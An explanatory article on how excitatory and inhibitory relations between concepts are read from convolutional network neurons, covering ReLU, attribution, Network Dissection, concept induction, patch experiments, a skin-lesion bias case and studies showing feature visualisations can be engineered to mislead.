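# Extracting excitatory and inhibitory relations between concepts from the neurons of convolutional networks

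## Concepts, neurons and signed connections in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that recognises images by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, units that take a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and pass on a result. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the network's answers are mostly right. Although nobody chooses what each neuron should respond to, many neurons in a trained network respond to a visual property that a person can name or recognise, such as a colour, a curve, a wheel or a dog's snout. The usual term for such a property is "concept".

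A connection between two neurons is excitatory if its weight is positive, so that activity in the earlier neuron raises activity in the later one, and inhibitory if its weight is negative, so that activity in the earlier neuron lowers it. Once researchers have matched the neurons to concepts, they can read the signs as relations between those concepts. For example, wheels are evidence for a car and snouts are evidence against it. A connection diagram is a graph of many such relations, and it is a possible explanation of how the network tells a car from a dog. How good the explanation is depends first on what the signs mean, which is less obvious than it seems.

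### How a convolutional layer computes

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A filter, or kernel, is a smaller grid of weights. A convolutional layer places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It then moves the filter one step and does the same, until it has covered the image. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses a 3×3 image holding the numbers 0 to 8 and a 2×2 filter with the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the top left corner, the filter covers 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. The layer also adds a bias, a constant that does not depend on the image, to every sum.

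The same chapter describes one of the simplest filters that need a negative weight, with weights of 1 and −1 side by side. It outputs 0 for two equal pixels, 1 for white (1) on the left and black (0) on the right, and −1 for the reverse, so it detects vertical edges. The chapter's code started from random weights and learned roughly 1.04 and −0.93 using only examples of the correct output, so the negative weight came from training.

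A colour image has three grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. A filter has a separate slice of weights for each input channel, and the layer sums the results over all the slices. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, one channel contributes 19 to a corner value of the output and a second contributes 37, for a total of 56. Each filter produces one output grid, which is a channel for the next layer, so a layer with 64 output channels has 64 filters.

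In research on these networks a "neuron" usually means one whole channel: a filter together with its grid of outputs. (Papers also write "unit" or "kernel" for the same thing.) A wheel neuron therefore has a value at every position, high where there is a wheel and low elsewhere. The weighted sum plus bias is the neuron's pre-activation:

pre-activation at position p = bias + the sum, over all earlier neurons i and all offsets d, of weight(i, d) × activation of i at position p + d

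The neuron applies a nonlinearity to this number and passes on the result, called its activation. The most common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero.

Because of the offsets in the formula, the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, not a single number. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied such grids in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. One of its curve-detecting neurons receives a 5×5 grid of weights from a simpler curve detector in the layer before. The strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are small and negative or close to zero. Detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron at every point along the curve. A car-detecting neuron in a later layer responds to wheels at the bottom of its input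 area and car windows at the top. In a diagram, "wheel excites car" is therefore short for "a wheel in the right place excites car", and the sign may differ from one place to another.

### Where the words come from

Excitation and inhibition are terms from physiology. Physiologists had long known that irritating a nerve makes its muscle contract, but in the 19th century they found a nerve that had the opposite effect. Sherrington (1932) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, that the finding took ten years to gain acceptance, until the Webers declared in 1848 that the vagus nerve inhibits the heart muscle. In 1863 Setschenov noticed that stimulating a frog's midbrain depressed its limb reflexes, the first experimental sign of inhibition within the nervous system itself.

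Two of Sherrington's points carry over to artificial networks almost unchanged. He found that excitation and inhibition add up algebraically at the individual nerve cell, as positive and negative terms do in a weighted sum. He also could measure inhibition only indirectly: "The only index available at present for inhibition is its effect on excitation." So he evoked a standard reflex twitch and measured how much smaller it became. He held that inhibition could also be at work in a resting centre, but that only an excitation would reveal it.

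In modern neuroscience, an input is excitatory if it makes the receiving cell more likely to fire and inhibitory if it makes the cell less likely to fire (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001, *Excitatory and Inhibitory Postsynaptic Potentials*). An input can therefore raise the cell's voltage and still be inhibitory. Their example cell rests at −60 millivolts and fires at −40, so an input that pulls it towards −50 raises the voltage from rest but holds it below the threshold.

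Most biological neurons either excite or inhibit other neurons, but not both. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) describes this as Dale's law, under which each neuron has a fixed excitatory or inhibitory identity and all its outgoing effects share one sign. The law has exceptions. *Paradoxical network excitation by glutamate release from VGluT3+ GABAergic interneurons* classifies almost all neurons in the cortex as excitatory or inhibitory by the transmitter they release, but also cites many reports of single neurons that release transmitters with different effects.

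An ordinary artificial neuron has no such constraint. A snout neuron can have a positive weight to a dog-head neuron and a negative weight to a car neuron, so a connection diagram has to mark the sign on each edge rather than on the node. Training may still move networks partway towards Dale's arrangement. In *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce compared networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The more accurate networks tended to have output layers in which the weights leaving a neuron agreed more in sign. This correlation does not show whether the agreement affects accuracy.

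### A car neuron

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on an invented neuron. Suppose a car neuron has three incoming connections and, leaving positions aside,

pre-activation = 0.8 × wheel + 0.6 × window − 1.2 × snout − 0.3

Each word stands for the activation of an earlier neuron that responds to that concept. The activation is 1 when the concept is clearly in the picture and 0 when it is not. The −0.3 is the bias.

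| Car parts in the picture | Pre-activation without snout | Pre-activation with snout | Output without snout | Output with snout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Window | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wheel and window | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

A snout always lowers the car neuron's pre-activation by 1.2, but it lowers the output by 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1.1, depending on what else is in the picture. Someone who recorded only outputs, and only on photographs of dogs on grass, would wrongly conclude that snouts have nothing to do with the car neuron.

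The cause is ReLU, which keeps positive values but sets negative ones to zero, so −0.3 and −1.5 are the same to every later layer. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) therefore question the use of knowing that an image drives a neuron far below zero. They argue that negative weights matter when excitation is also present. For example, a duck's bill might activate a banana neuron if nothing counteracted it. They study "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same neuron at once. The bottom row of the table, with the snout added, is such a case, and could represent a dog leaning out of a parked car. The neuron is silent even though the car is there, so inhibition can make a neuron miss a concept that is present.

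Any method that works from activations after ReLU has this problem. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) note in *What is Missing?* that a concept that suppresses a neuron then looks the same as one that merely fails to activate it. A higher resting level would help reveal suppression. If the car neuron had a bias of +1.5, a picture without car parts would give 1.5, and a snout would cut that to 0.3. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues report in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* that many neurons in two macaque visual areas fire at an elevated baseline, which one visual feature raises and another lowers.

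### Three meanings of "A inhibits B"

Researchers say that one concept inhibits another on three different kinds of evidence, and the evidence need not agree.

Some researchers use "inhibition" to mean a negative weight. Olah and colleagues read the grids of weights in InceptionV1 this way. Where a weight is negative, the earlier neuron inhibits the later one by firing in that position. The weight is the same for every image.

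Others use "inhibition" to mean that one neuron has a negative effect on another for a given image. For neurons in adjacent layers, this effect is the weight between them multiplied by the earlier neuron's activation on that image. Hamblin and colleagues extend this to layers further apart by multiplying the earlier activation by the gradient, the rate at which the later neuron's activation changes as the earlier one increases. These products are called attributions.

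A third usage is experimental. Concept A inhibits neuron B if adding A to the image makes B less active. Hesse and colleagues define inhibition this way, always relative to the rest of the image, and say that a neuron inhibited by a concept encodes that concept's absence.

The weight from the snout neuron to the car neuron is −1.2. On a photograph of a car with no dog, adding a snout would lower the car neuron's output from 1.1 to 0, so the relation is inhibitory by both weight and experiment. The attribution on this photograph is −1.2 × 0 = 0 because the snout neuron is inactive, so it does not reveal the relation. On a photograph of a dog on grass, the attribution to the pre-activation is −1.2, but the experiment shows no effect because the output is 0 with or without the snout.

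Pasting a snout into a picture can change other neurons besides the snout neuron, so the experiment can even show the wrong sign. In a picture with only a window, the output is 0.3. If we add a snout whose round black nose fully activates the wheel neuron, while the snout neuron responds only at 0.5, the pre-activation gains 0.8 and loses 0.6, and the output rises to 0.5. The experiment shows excitation, although the snout neuron's weight and attribution (−0.6) are both negative. A similar experiment can suggest inhibition where no inhibitory connection exists. If we delete the car neuron's snout connection and paste a snout over the wheel of a car, the output drops from 1.1 to 0.3 because the snout hides the wheel.

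It is safer to define excitation and inhibition on a neuron's pre-activation than on its output. With wheel, window and snout all present, the pre-activation is −0.1. ReLU is flat there, so the gradient of the output is zero for all three concepts, including snout, which turned the neuron off. A connection is therefore called excitatory if more of the earlier concept raises the later neuron's pre-activation, and inhibitory if more of it lowers it. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so an attribution between adjacent layers can be zero where the weight is not, but it can never have the opposite sign. This guarantee doesn't hold over several layers. If snout inhibits car and car inhibits dog, a snout can raise the dog neuron by turning off the car neuron, provided the car neuron was active.

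### Why a network needs negative weights

Wang, Powell and colleagues proved in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022, published at ICCV 2023) that a network without negative weights cannot represent every function. Their theorem covers feedforward networks with zero or positive weights, any biases, and an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU. These networks preserve order, meaning that if no input value decreases, no output value decreases.

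A weighted sum with non-negative weights cannot fall when its inputs rise. Adding a bias shifts every sum equally, and a non-decreasing activation function preserves their order, so the output of a network built from such layers cannot fall when its inputs rise either. Adding a snout to a car, however, lowers the car neuron's output from 1.1 to 0. The neuron's negative bias could not have caused this drop, because a bias lowers the pre-activation by the same amount on every picture.

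Their counterexample is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. An order-preserving network must give (1,1) at least as high an output as (1,0), but XOR is 0 for (1,1) and 1 for (1,0). The network is therefore wrong by at least a half on one of the two, however many neurons it has. Given enough neurons, ordinary networks with weights of both signs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region to any desired accuracy, but non-negative networks cannot.

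Wang and colleagues extend the result to convolutional layers, which can be written as matrix multiplications, to max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a neighbourhood, and to skip connections, which carry values past a layer. They also describe geometrically which classifications a non-negative network cannot make. With two inputs, it cannot form a closed boundary around a class or a boundary that slopes upward, and it cannot assign two separate regions to one class and the gap between them to the other.

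A single negative weight can be enough to compute XOR. The expression ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1) gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs, and its only negative weight is −2. A circuit in the trained network InceptionV1 has some of the properties of XOR. Olah and colleagues traced one pathway for dog heads facing left and another for dog heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

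The theorem concerns what a network can represent, not how many negative weights a good network has or where they should go. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference abstract, states that half of the learned weights in a typical deep network are negative, and argues that an account built only from parts (a rabbit from legs, ears and eyes) is therefore incomplete. Negative weights do not have to be between layers. In Abel and Ullman's network, which obeys Dale's law, all connections between layers are excitatory, but each of its small repeating circuits contains inhibitory neurons, so the network is consistent with the theorem.

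### From neurons to a diagram

The invented example started with known concepts, but in a real network researchers first have to find them. They look for what each neuron responds to and label it with a concept, if one fits. (Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a network can spread one concept over many neurons, which is known as superposition.) Next they estimate the sign and strength of each link between the labelled neurons from the weights, from attributions or from experiments on pictures. They then assemble the links into a diagram or a set of rules, leaving most of them out to keep it readable. Finally, they test the result against the network. For example, if the diagram shows snout inhibiting car, switching off the snout neuron on the photograph of the dog in the parked car should restore the car neuron's activation from 0 to 1.1.

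## Deciding which concepts excite a neuron and which silence it

A trained network consists of numbered channels and the weights between them. Channel 379 of InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, for example, detects curves, which researchers had to work out from its behaviour. Most methods of naming neurons start from the images that activate a neuron most, so they find the concepts that excite it. Finding the concepts that silence it takes a separate search, because a neuron can be inactive for many reasons.

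### Images that excite a neuron

The simplest method is to run a large set of images through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and examine the top few. Researchers usually crop each image to the neuron's receptive field, the region that can affect its value at a given position, and then look for something the crops have in common. The label can change with the image set, the number of crops and the researcher's choice of word. A wheel neuron tested only on photographs of streets might be mislabeled as a car neuron.

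Researchers can also use feature visualisation to generate an image that excites a neuron. The method starts from random noise, calculates how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation. After many repetitions, the image usually excites the neuron far more than any photograph does. Without restrictions, the method tends to produce patterns that mean nothing to a person, so researchers restrict it, for example by randomly cropping the image and adding noise at every step. The final image therefore depends on both the neuron and these restrictions.

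### Overlap with a labelled concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judgement with a score. They merged several datasets into one, Broden, whose labels mark which pixels of an image belong to a concept such as a wheel, a dog or the colour red. (Labels for scenes and textures cover the whole image.) They then treated each neuron as if its task were to mark every pixel of one concept:

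1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the threshold.
3. Measure how well the marked pixels overlap with the pixels that carry the concept's label.
4. Repeat for all 1,197 concepts and keep the one with the best overlap.

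The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), added up over the dataset:

IoU(neuron, concept) = number of pixels in both the neuron's mask and the concept's mask / number of pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a neuron marks 100 pixels, wheels cover 300 pixels, and 80 pixels belong to both. The union is 320 pixels, so the score is 80/320 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

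That cut-off looks very low, and even the examples on Bau and colleagues' project page score only between about 0.09 and 0.29. Scores are low partly because the neuron's mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of them, the score cannot exceed 0.1 even when every marked pixel lies on the concept. The mask of a neuron that responds only to dogs' heads will also never cover the whole dog. A low score can therefore accompany either a good label or a bad one. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The number of detectors matters more for a connection diagram, because the cut-off determines which nodes get a name.

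They also asked people to check the labels. For each neuron, raters saw 15 images, highlighted where the neuron was most active, and said whether a phrase described most of the highlighted regions. The network was AlexNet, trained to recognise places. The check covered only neurons with a human-written description that raters had already accepted. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that neurons in early layers detect.

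To test whether single neurons are the right things to label, Bau and colleagues compared them with random mixtures of neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The concepts in Broden therefore line up much better with individual neurons than with random mixtures, although some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

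### Labels from two contrasting sets of images

Concept induction needs only a list of the objects in each image, whereas Network Dissection needs images with concepts marked pixel by pixel. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) applied concept induction to a network they had trained to distinguish ten kinds of scene, including kitchens, streets and snowy mountains. They studied the 64 neurons of a dense layer, where each neuron has one value for the whole image instead of a grid of values.

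For each neuron they formed a positive set from the test images on which it reached at least 80% of its maximum, and a negative set from those on which it stayed at or below 20%. A program called ECII then searched a hierarchy of concepts derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the method, give the example of a neuron that is active for cars, trucks and motorcycles but not for bicycles or pedestrians. The program might label it "motor vehicle". It ranks descriptions by their coverage:

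coverage(E) = (positive images that fit E + negative images that do not fit E) / all images in the two sets

High coverage is easy to reach when the negative set is much larger than the positive one. With 10 positive and 400 negative images, a concept that appears in none of these images scores 400/410, or about 0.98. All 64 labels had a coverage of at least 0.88, so coverage does little to distinguish good labels from bad ones.

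The researchers therefore tested each label on new pictures, retrieving up to 100 per label from Google Images. They used 80% of each label's pictures for a first check and counted the label as confirmed if its neuron activated on at least 80% of the pictures in that check. This confirmed 32 of the 64 labels. On the remaining pictures, they used a rank-based statistical test to compare the neuron's activations for each confirmed label with its activations for other labels. The difference was significant for 29 of the 32.

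| Label of the neuron | Active on pictures of its label | Active on other pictures | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% | Yes |
| Dishwasher | 96% | 25% | Yes |
| Snowy mountain (neuron 19) | 98% | 47% | Yes |
| Fence | 99% | 78% | Yes |
| Cars (neuron 28) | 98% | 73% | No |
| Little bear, cabinet dresser | 0% | 55% | Label not confirmed |

The weak point is the third column, which runs from 23% to 78% across the 32 confirmed neurons and averages about 53%, so a typical confirmed neuron was active on about half the pictures that did not match its label. Sen Sarma and colleagues define this column differently, as the share of the label's own pictures on which some other neuron activates, while the glossary by Dalal and colleagues gives the meaning used here. The published data fit the glossary, because a neuron's median activation on non-matching pictures is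 zero whenever the percentage is below 50 and positive whenever it is above. The data also suggest that "active" meant any value above zero, which is a low threshold.

Most of these labels are still informative, because the neurons respond more strongly to pictures that match them. The snowy-mountain neuron in the table averaged 5.39 on snowy mountains and 1.09 on everything else. The fence neuron's averages were much closer, at 2.96 and 1.80. If a diagram showed fence inhibiting some later neuron, that inhibition would also occur in most pictures without a fence. Labels also repeat. Six of the 32 confirmed neurons are called "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise.

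### Why an inactive neuron is hard to interpret

A low activation can mean suppression or merely a lack of excitation, as with the car neuron in the previous section. The negative set in concept induction is therefore not a list of things that silence the neuron.

The same ambiguity affects labels that contain NOT. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Because there are far too many combinations to try them all, their search keeps the ten best labels found so far, combines each with further concepts, and repeats this with the ten best results until the labels reach a chosen length. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. They inspected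 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination. Of those 88, 10 had labels of the form "one thing AND NOT another".

"AND NOT blue" in a neuron's label means that the neuron's mask does not overlap with blue, which does not show that blue inhibits the neuron. Suppose the neuron marks 100 pixels, all of them water that is not blue, in a dataset where water covers 400 pixels and half of that water is blue. The label "water" scores 100/400 = 0.25 and the label "water AND NOT blue" scores 100/200 = 0.5. The neuron could have a strong negative weight from a blue detector, or it could have no connection to blue at all and respond to the brown of muddy rivers. The score is the same in both cases because it depends only on where the top 0.5% of activations lie, so a value just below the threshold counts the same as one far below zero.

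Later work has improved the search. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also label lower ranges of activation, arguing that the highest activations give an incomplete picture of a neuron. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces the step-by-step search, which can miss the best formula, with one that is certain to find it. Both still choose labels by overlap, so evidence that a concept suppresses a neuron has to come from presenting the concept to the network and observing a fall in the neuron's activation.

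### What it takes to encode an absence

The definition of inhibition that Hesse and colleagues use, introduced in the previous section, is such a comparison. In symbols, with C = 1 if the concept is present in image x and C = 0 if it is not, a neuron with activation f encodes the concept's absence if

f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

Taken literally, this also includes a snout that merely hides a wheel, so any experiment based on it has to control for what the added concept hides.

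They then showed that a network can build such a neuron by combining a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept with a source of positive input for that weight to reduce. In the car neuron, wheels and windows provide the positive input and the snout has the negative weight, so the neuron encodes the presence of car parts and the absence of a snout. The positive input could also come from a positive bias or an average over the previous layer.

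This construction proves that encoded absences are possible. To see whether training produces them, Hesse and colleagues first used a task small enough to inspect completely. Each image was 32×32 pixels and contained 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue, and half the images also contained one green pixel. A network with two layers of two channels had to say whether there was a green pixel. (Training did not always succeed, so they ran it five times and reported the best result.)

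The output for "no green pixel" was positive when the image had no green pixel and negative when it had one. Its weights matched the construction exactly, with a positive connection from the channel that responded to red and blue and a negative one from the channel that responded to green. The usual explanation methods highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which appear in both classes and don't distinguish them, so someone relying on those methods would have missed the green pixel that determined the answer.

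The other output detected green as intended, but red and blue pixels inhibited it even though they were equally common in both classes. The network had learned almost mirror-image weights for the two outputs. A neuron can therefore encode an absence that doesn't help with the task, and an inhibitory edge in a diagram need not correspond to evidence.

### Two ways to find what silences a neuron

Hesse and colleagues propose changes to two familiar methods. Attribution normally takes an image of a class and finds which parts of it raised or lowered the output for that class. Photographs of cars seldom contain snouts, so this rarely shows that a snout lowers the output for "car". Hesse and colleagues therefore calculate the attribution for "car" on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. On a photograph of a dog, the snout then receives a negative value.

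Their second proposal is to reverse feature visualisation by synthesising the image that minimises the neuron's pre-activation. One can also search a dataset for the patches with the lowest pre-activations, as they did for large networks.

They tried both on a small network whose weights they had set by hand to imitate a motion detector in the fly. They therefore knew the correct answer in advance, which is never the case for a network trained on photographs. One output adds left-to-right motion and subtracts right-to-left motion. The standard methods showed only the left-to-right motion, while the altered ones showed the right-to-left motion that suppresses the output.

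Non-target attributions are noisy, so a negative value does not prove that the concept inhibits the output. The method also takes a lot of computation, because attributions for each output must be calculated on images of all the other classes. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, Hesse and colleagues suggest first finding the patches that activate a neuron least, then calculating attributions only on the images those patches came from. With ten such images per channel, the average negative attribution in a ResNet-50 was 178, compared with 112 for ten random images. The average for random images was still well over half as large, either because they contain similar suppressors or because of noise.

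### The patch test

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of methods for labelling neurons, distinguishes labels based on the similarity between a concept and a neuron's activation from labels based on an intervention. Network Dissection measures similarity, whereas Hesse and colleagues intervened by pasting patches into photographs and measuring how the neuron's activation changed.

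For every channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, the researchers took the 100 ImageNet images that excited it most. They pasted a 48×48 patch into a random corner of each image. The patch was either random or one of those that gave the channel its highest or lowest values. The random patches control for covering part of the image and for the unnatural edges that pasting creates.

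| Patch | Mean activation, VGG19 | Mean activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A random patch barely changed the activation, but a least-activating patch removed about two thirds of it in VGG19 and more than four fifths in ResNet-50. The pattern held for other patch sizes and numbers of images. Pasting in concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had labelled with NOT gave a mean activation of 2.51 in VGG19, against 2.53 for random patches in the same channels. In ResNet-50 there was no difference. This confirms on real networks that a NOT in such a label does not mean that the concept suppresses the neuron.

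With 64×64 patches, the VGG19 average fell to −0.38, so it must have been measured before ReLU. Part of the drop may therefore come from strongly negative values in the corner with the patch, which ReLU would set to zero before they reached the next layer. The experiment shows that the patches inhibit the neuron's pre-activation, but their effect on its output could be smaller.

The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels tested in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. This is partly expected, because Hesse and colleagues chose the patches that gave each channel its lowest values in the whole validation set, and any neuron with negative weights will have some lowest-scoring patches. The test also shows that the patches keep their effect inside photographs that strongly excite the neuron. The effect varied in earlier parts of ResNet-50. Compared with random patches, least-activating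 patches reduced the mean from 0.07 to 0.02 in the first of the network's four stages, but only from 0.45 to 0.38 in the second and from 0.24 to 0.18 in the third.

Another experiment tested whether this suppression changes the network's answer. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel in the penultimate layer and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the image's border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that shows another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. So inhibition did change some answers, but most of the 84% came from activations the patches raised. They used only one channel per image, and a test with several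 might find a larger effect.

### Dog breeds and skin lesions

Hesse and colleagues looked at channels of ResNet-50 that contribute at least 5% of the total attribution for some class, and compared the patches that excite each channel with the patches that inhibit it. They repeatedly found that a channel excited by one class was inhibited by a closely related one. For example, one channel responds to features of the Border Collie and is inhibited by features of the Leonberger, another long-haired dog. This would make sense because few features separate two similar breeds, so it is useful to rule out the alternative. A car is easy to tell from a dog without this check.

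The evidence for this pattern is qualitative. The paper illustrates it with three channels, and for each one the researchers hand-picked three of eight patches to show a single concept. They print all eight inhibiting patches for two of the channels, and these show several different concepts. As a partial check, ResNet-50 classified the patches itself, and in each of the three cases it assigned at least one inhibiting patch to a class related to the exciting one, such as "German shepherd". It is still unknown how common the pattern is across all the channels.

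The evidence from the skin-lesion experiment is stronger because Hesse and colleagues created the inhibiting relation themselves. In a public collection of lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear next to a colourful patch, and a network can learn to look for the patch instead of examining the lesion. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this association by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. A common remedy is to penalise the network during training whenever the patch contributes to the output "benign". They compared this remedy with a version that also penalises any contribution, positive or negative, to the output "malignant".

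| Accuracy of the network | Patches on benign images, as in training | Patches on malignant images instead | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Penalty for both outputs | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

With the usual remedy, the network recognised just 17% of the malignant lesions when the patches were moved to the malignant images, although the remedy looks adequate when tested only on images without patches. The network had stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used its absence as evidence for "malignant", and attribution for the malignant output gave the patch a negative value. Adding the second penalty raised recognition to 43%, and the result on images without patches then matched the 0.81 of a network trained on unbiased data.

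Hesse and colleagues conclude that the bias was largely gone. This seems to overstate the result, since the network recognised only 43% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 88% of those without one. The example is still the clearest practical case for recording inhibitory relations, because a diagram with only the excitatory edges would have made the partly corrected network look sound.

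### Whether people can guess what silences a neuron

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether a neuron's inhibiting concept is some kind of opposite of its exciting concept, in which case nobody would need to search for it. The test involved 48 people and 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1, one early, one middle and one late. The features were combinations of neurons found by cluster analysis, because earlier research had found that people could easily interpret such combinations.

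In each trial, a participant saw six images that strongly excited a feature. Nine other images appeared beside them: another that excited the feature, the one that inhibited it most, and seven distractors that had only a modest effect. The participant picked the exciting image first and then the inhibiting one, and learned the correct answers after every trial. Participants were good at identifying the exciting image in all three layers. They identified the inhibiting image significantly more often in the first layer than in the other two.

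The first layer is easier because its neurons detect simple contrasts, which have opposites. If orange above black excites a feature, black above orange inhibits it. A dog's face has no such opposite, and in the later layers Hamblin and colleagues found that the pairings of exciting and inhibiting images seemed arbitrary.

The main results are compatible, although this seems to clash with the finding that Leonbergers inhibit a Border Collie channel. A concept can reliably silence a neuron even when people cannot predict that it will. The patch test shows that certain images lower a neuron's activation, and it does not require anyone to guess those images beforehand. The human experiment shows that people cannot predict such images from the exciting ones, but it did not measure how strongly the images suppress the feature.

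The findings conflict somewhat on how orderly inhibition is in late layers. If related classes usually inhibited each other, people might have done better in the late layer, where a picture of a similar animal would be a sensible guess. Several differences between the studies could explain why they did not. Hesse and colleagues chose channels that matter for a particular class and showed hand-picked patches from a newer network, while Hamblin and colleagues used randomly chosen features and only the most inhibiting image for each. Repeating the guessing task with random channels and unselected patches from the last layer of ResNet-50 would do much to settle the question. Until then, a diagram's inhibitory labels have to be measured, because intuition about opposites is unreliable beyond the first layer.

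### Missing words and concepts that occur together

A method that picks labels from a list can only find concepts on that list. Bau and colleagues warn that a neuron scores badly if it matches a concept that people would recognise but that Broden lacks. Such a neuron may also be given the nearest available label. Mu and Andreas describe a neuron that Network Dissection labels "bullring". When they use longer formulas, they find that it responds to sports fields in general, including baseball fields and tennis courts but not football fields, and the score rises from 0.05 to 0.17. Another neuron is labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These all have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

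Newer methods draw on a larger vocabulary. Lee and colleagues describe CLIP-Dissect, which takes the images that excite a neuron most and uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to find the best match among 20,000 common English words. Another method, MILAN, generates a short description in ordinary language. Both start from highly activating images, so the larger vocabulary improves the names of exciting concepts but doesn't help identify silencing ones. Methods that need marked pixels are limited by their data. According to *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate neuron labels, the compositional method also requires images with concepts outlined.

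Concepts that often appear together cause a different kind of error. In AlexNet, Network Dissection labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Crosswalks consist of parallel stripes, so both labels fit the same images, and telling them apart would require pictures of stripes that are not crosswalks. Concept induction is more exposed to this problem because it uses lists of the objects in each image and ignores their locations. Its confirmed labels include "toilet", "bidet" and "toilet tissue" for three different neurons. Each neuron may detect the object it is named after, but a neuron that responds to bathroom tiles could be given any of these labels. Searching the web for "bidet" would not reveal the mistake, because most pictures of bidets show a bathroom.

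Patches have the same weakness. A 48×48 patch cut from a photograph of a Leonberger contains fur, a colour, perhaps part of an ear and some background, and any of these could be inhibiting the channel. The experiment shows that the patch silences the channel, but attributing that effect to the concept "Leonberger" is the researchers' interpretation.

An incorrect neuron label can make an edge misleading even when the connection's sign and strength are right. If the neuron labeled "crosswalk" actually detects stripes, a diagram that shows crosswalk inhibiting some animal would misrepresent what happens when the network processes an image of a zebra.

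### Pictures that misrepresent a neuron

Feature visualisation avoids the vocabulary problem because it yields a picture instead of a word. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the picture can be unrelated to what the neuron does on photographs. They built a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They added a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because a visualisation begins as noise. Depending on the classifier's output, a large negative input inhibits either the feather signal or the doughnut signal, pushing it below zero so that ReLU removes it. Applied to every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, this method made all their visualisations misleading and lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

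A second version needs no classifier. It relies on visualisations exciting a neuron far more than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added a component to each neuron in one layer of ResNet-50 that stays at zero for photographs but dominates the neuron's output at the extreme activations visualisations cause. The visualisations of all 512 neurons in the layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

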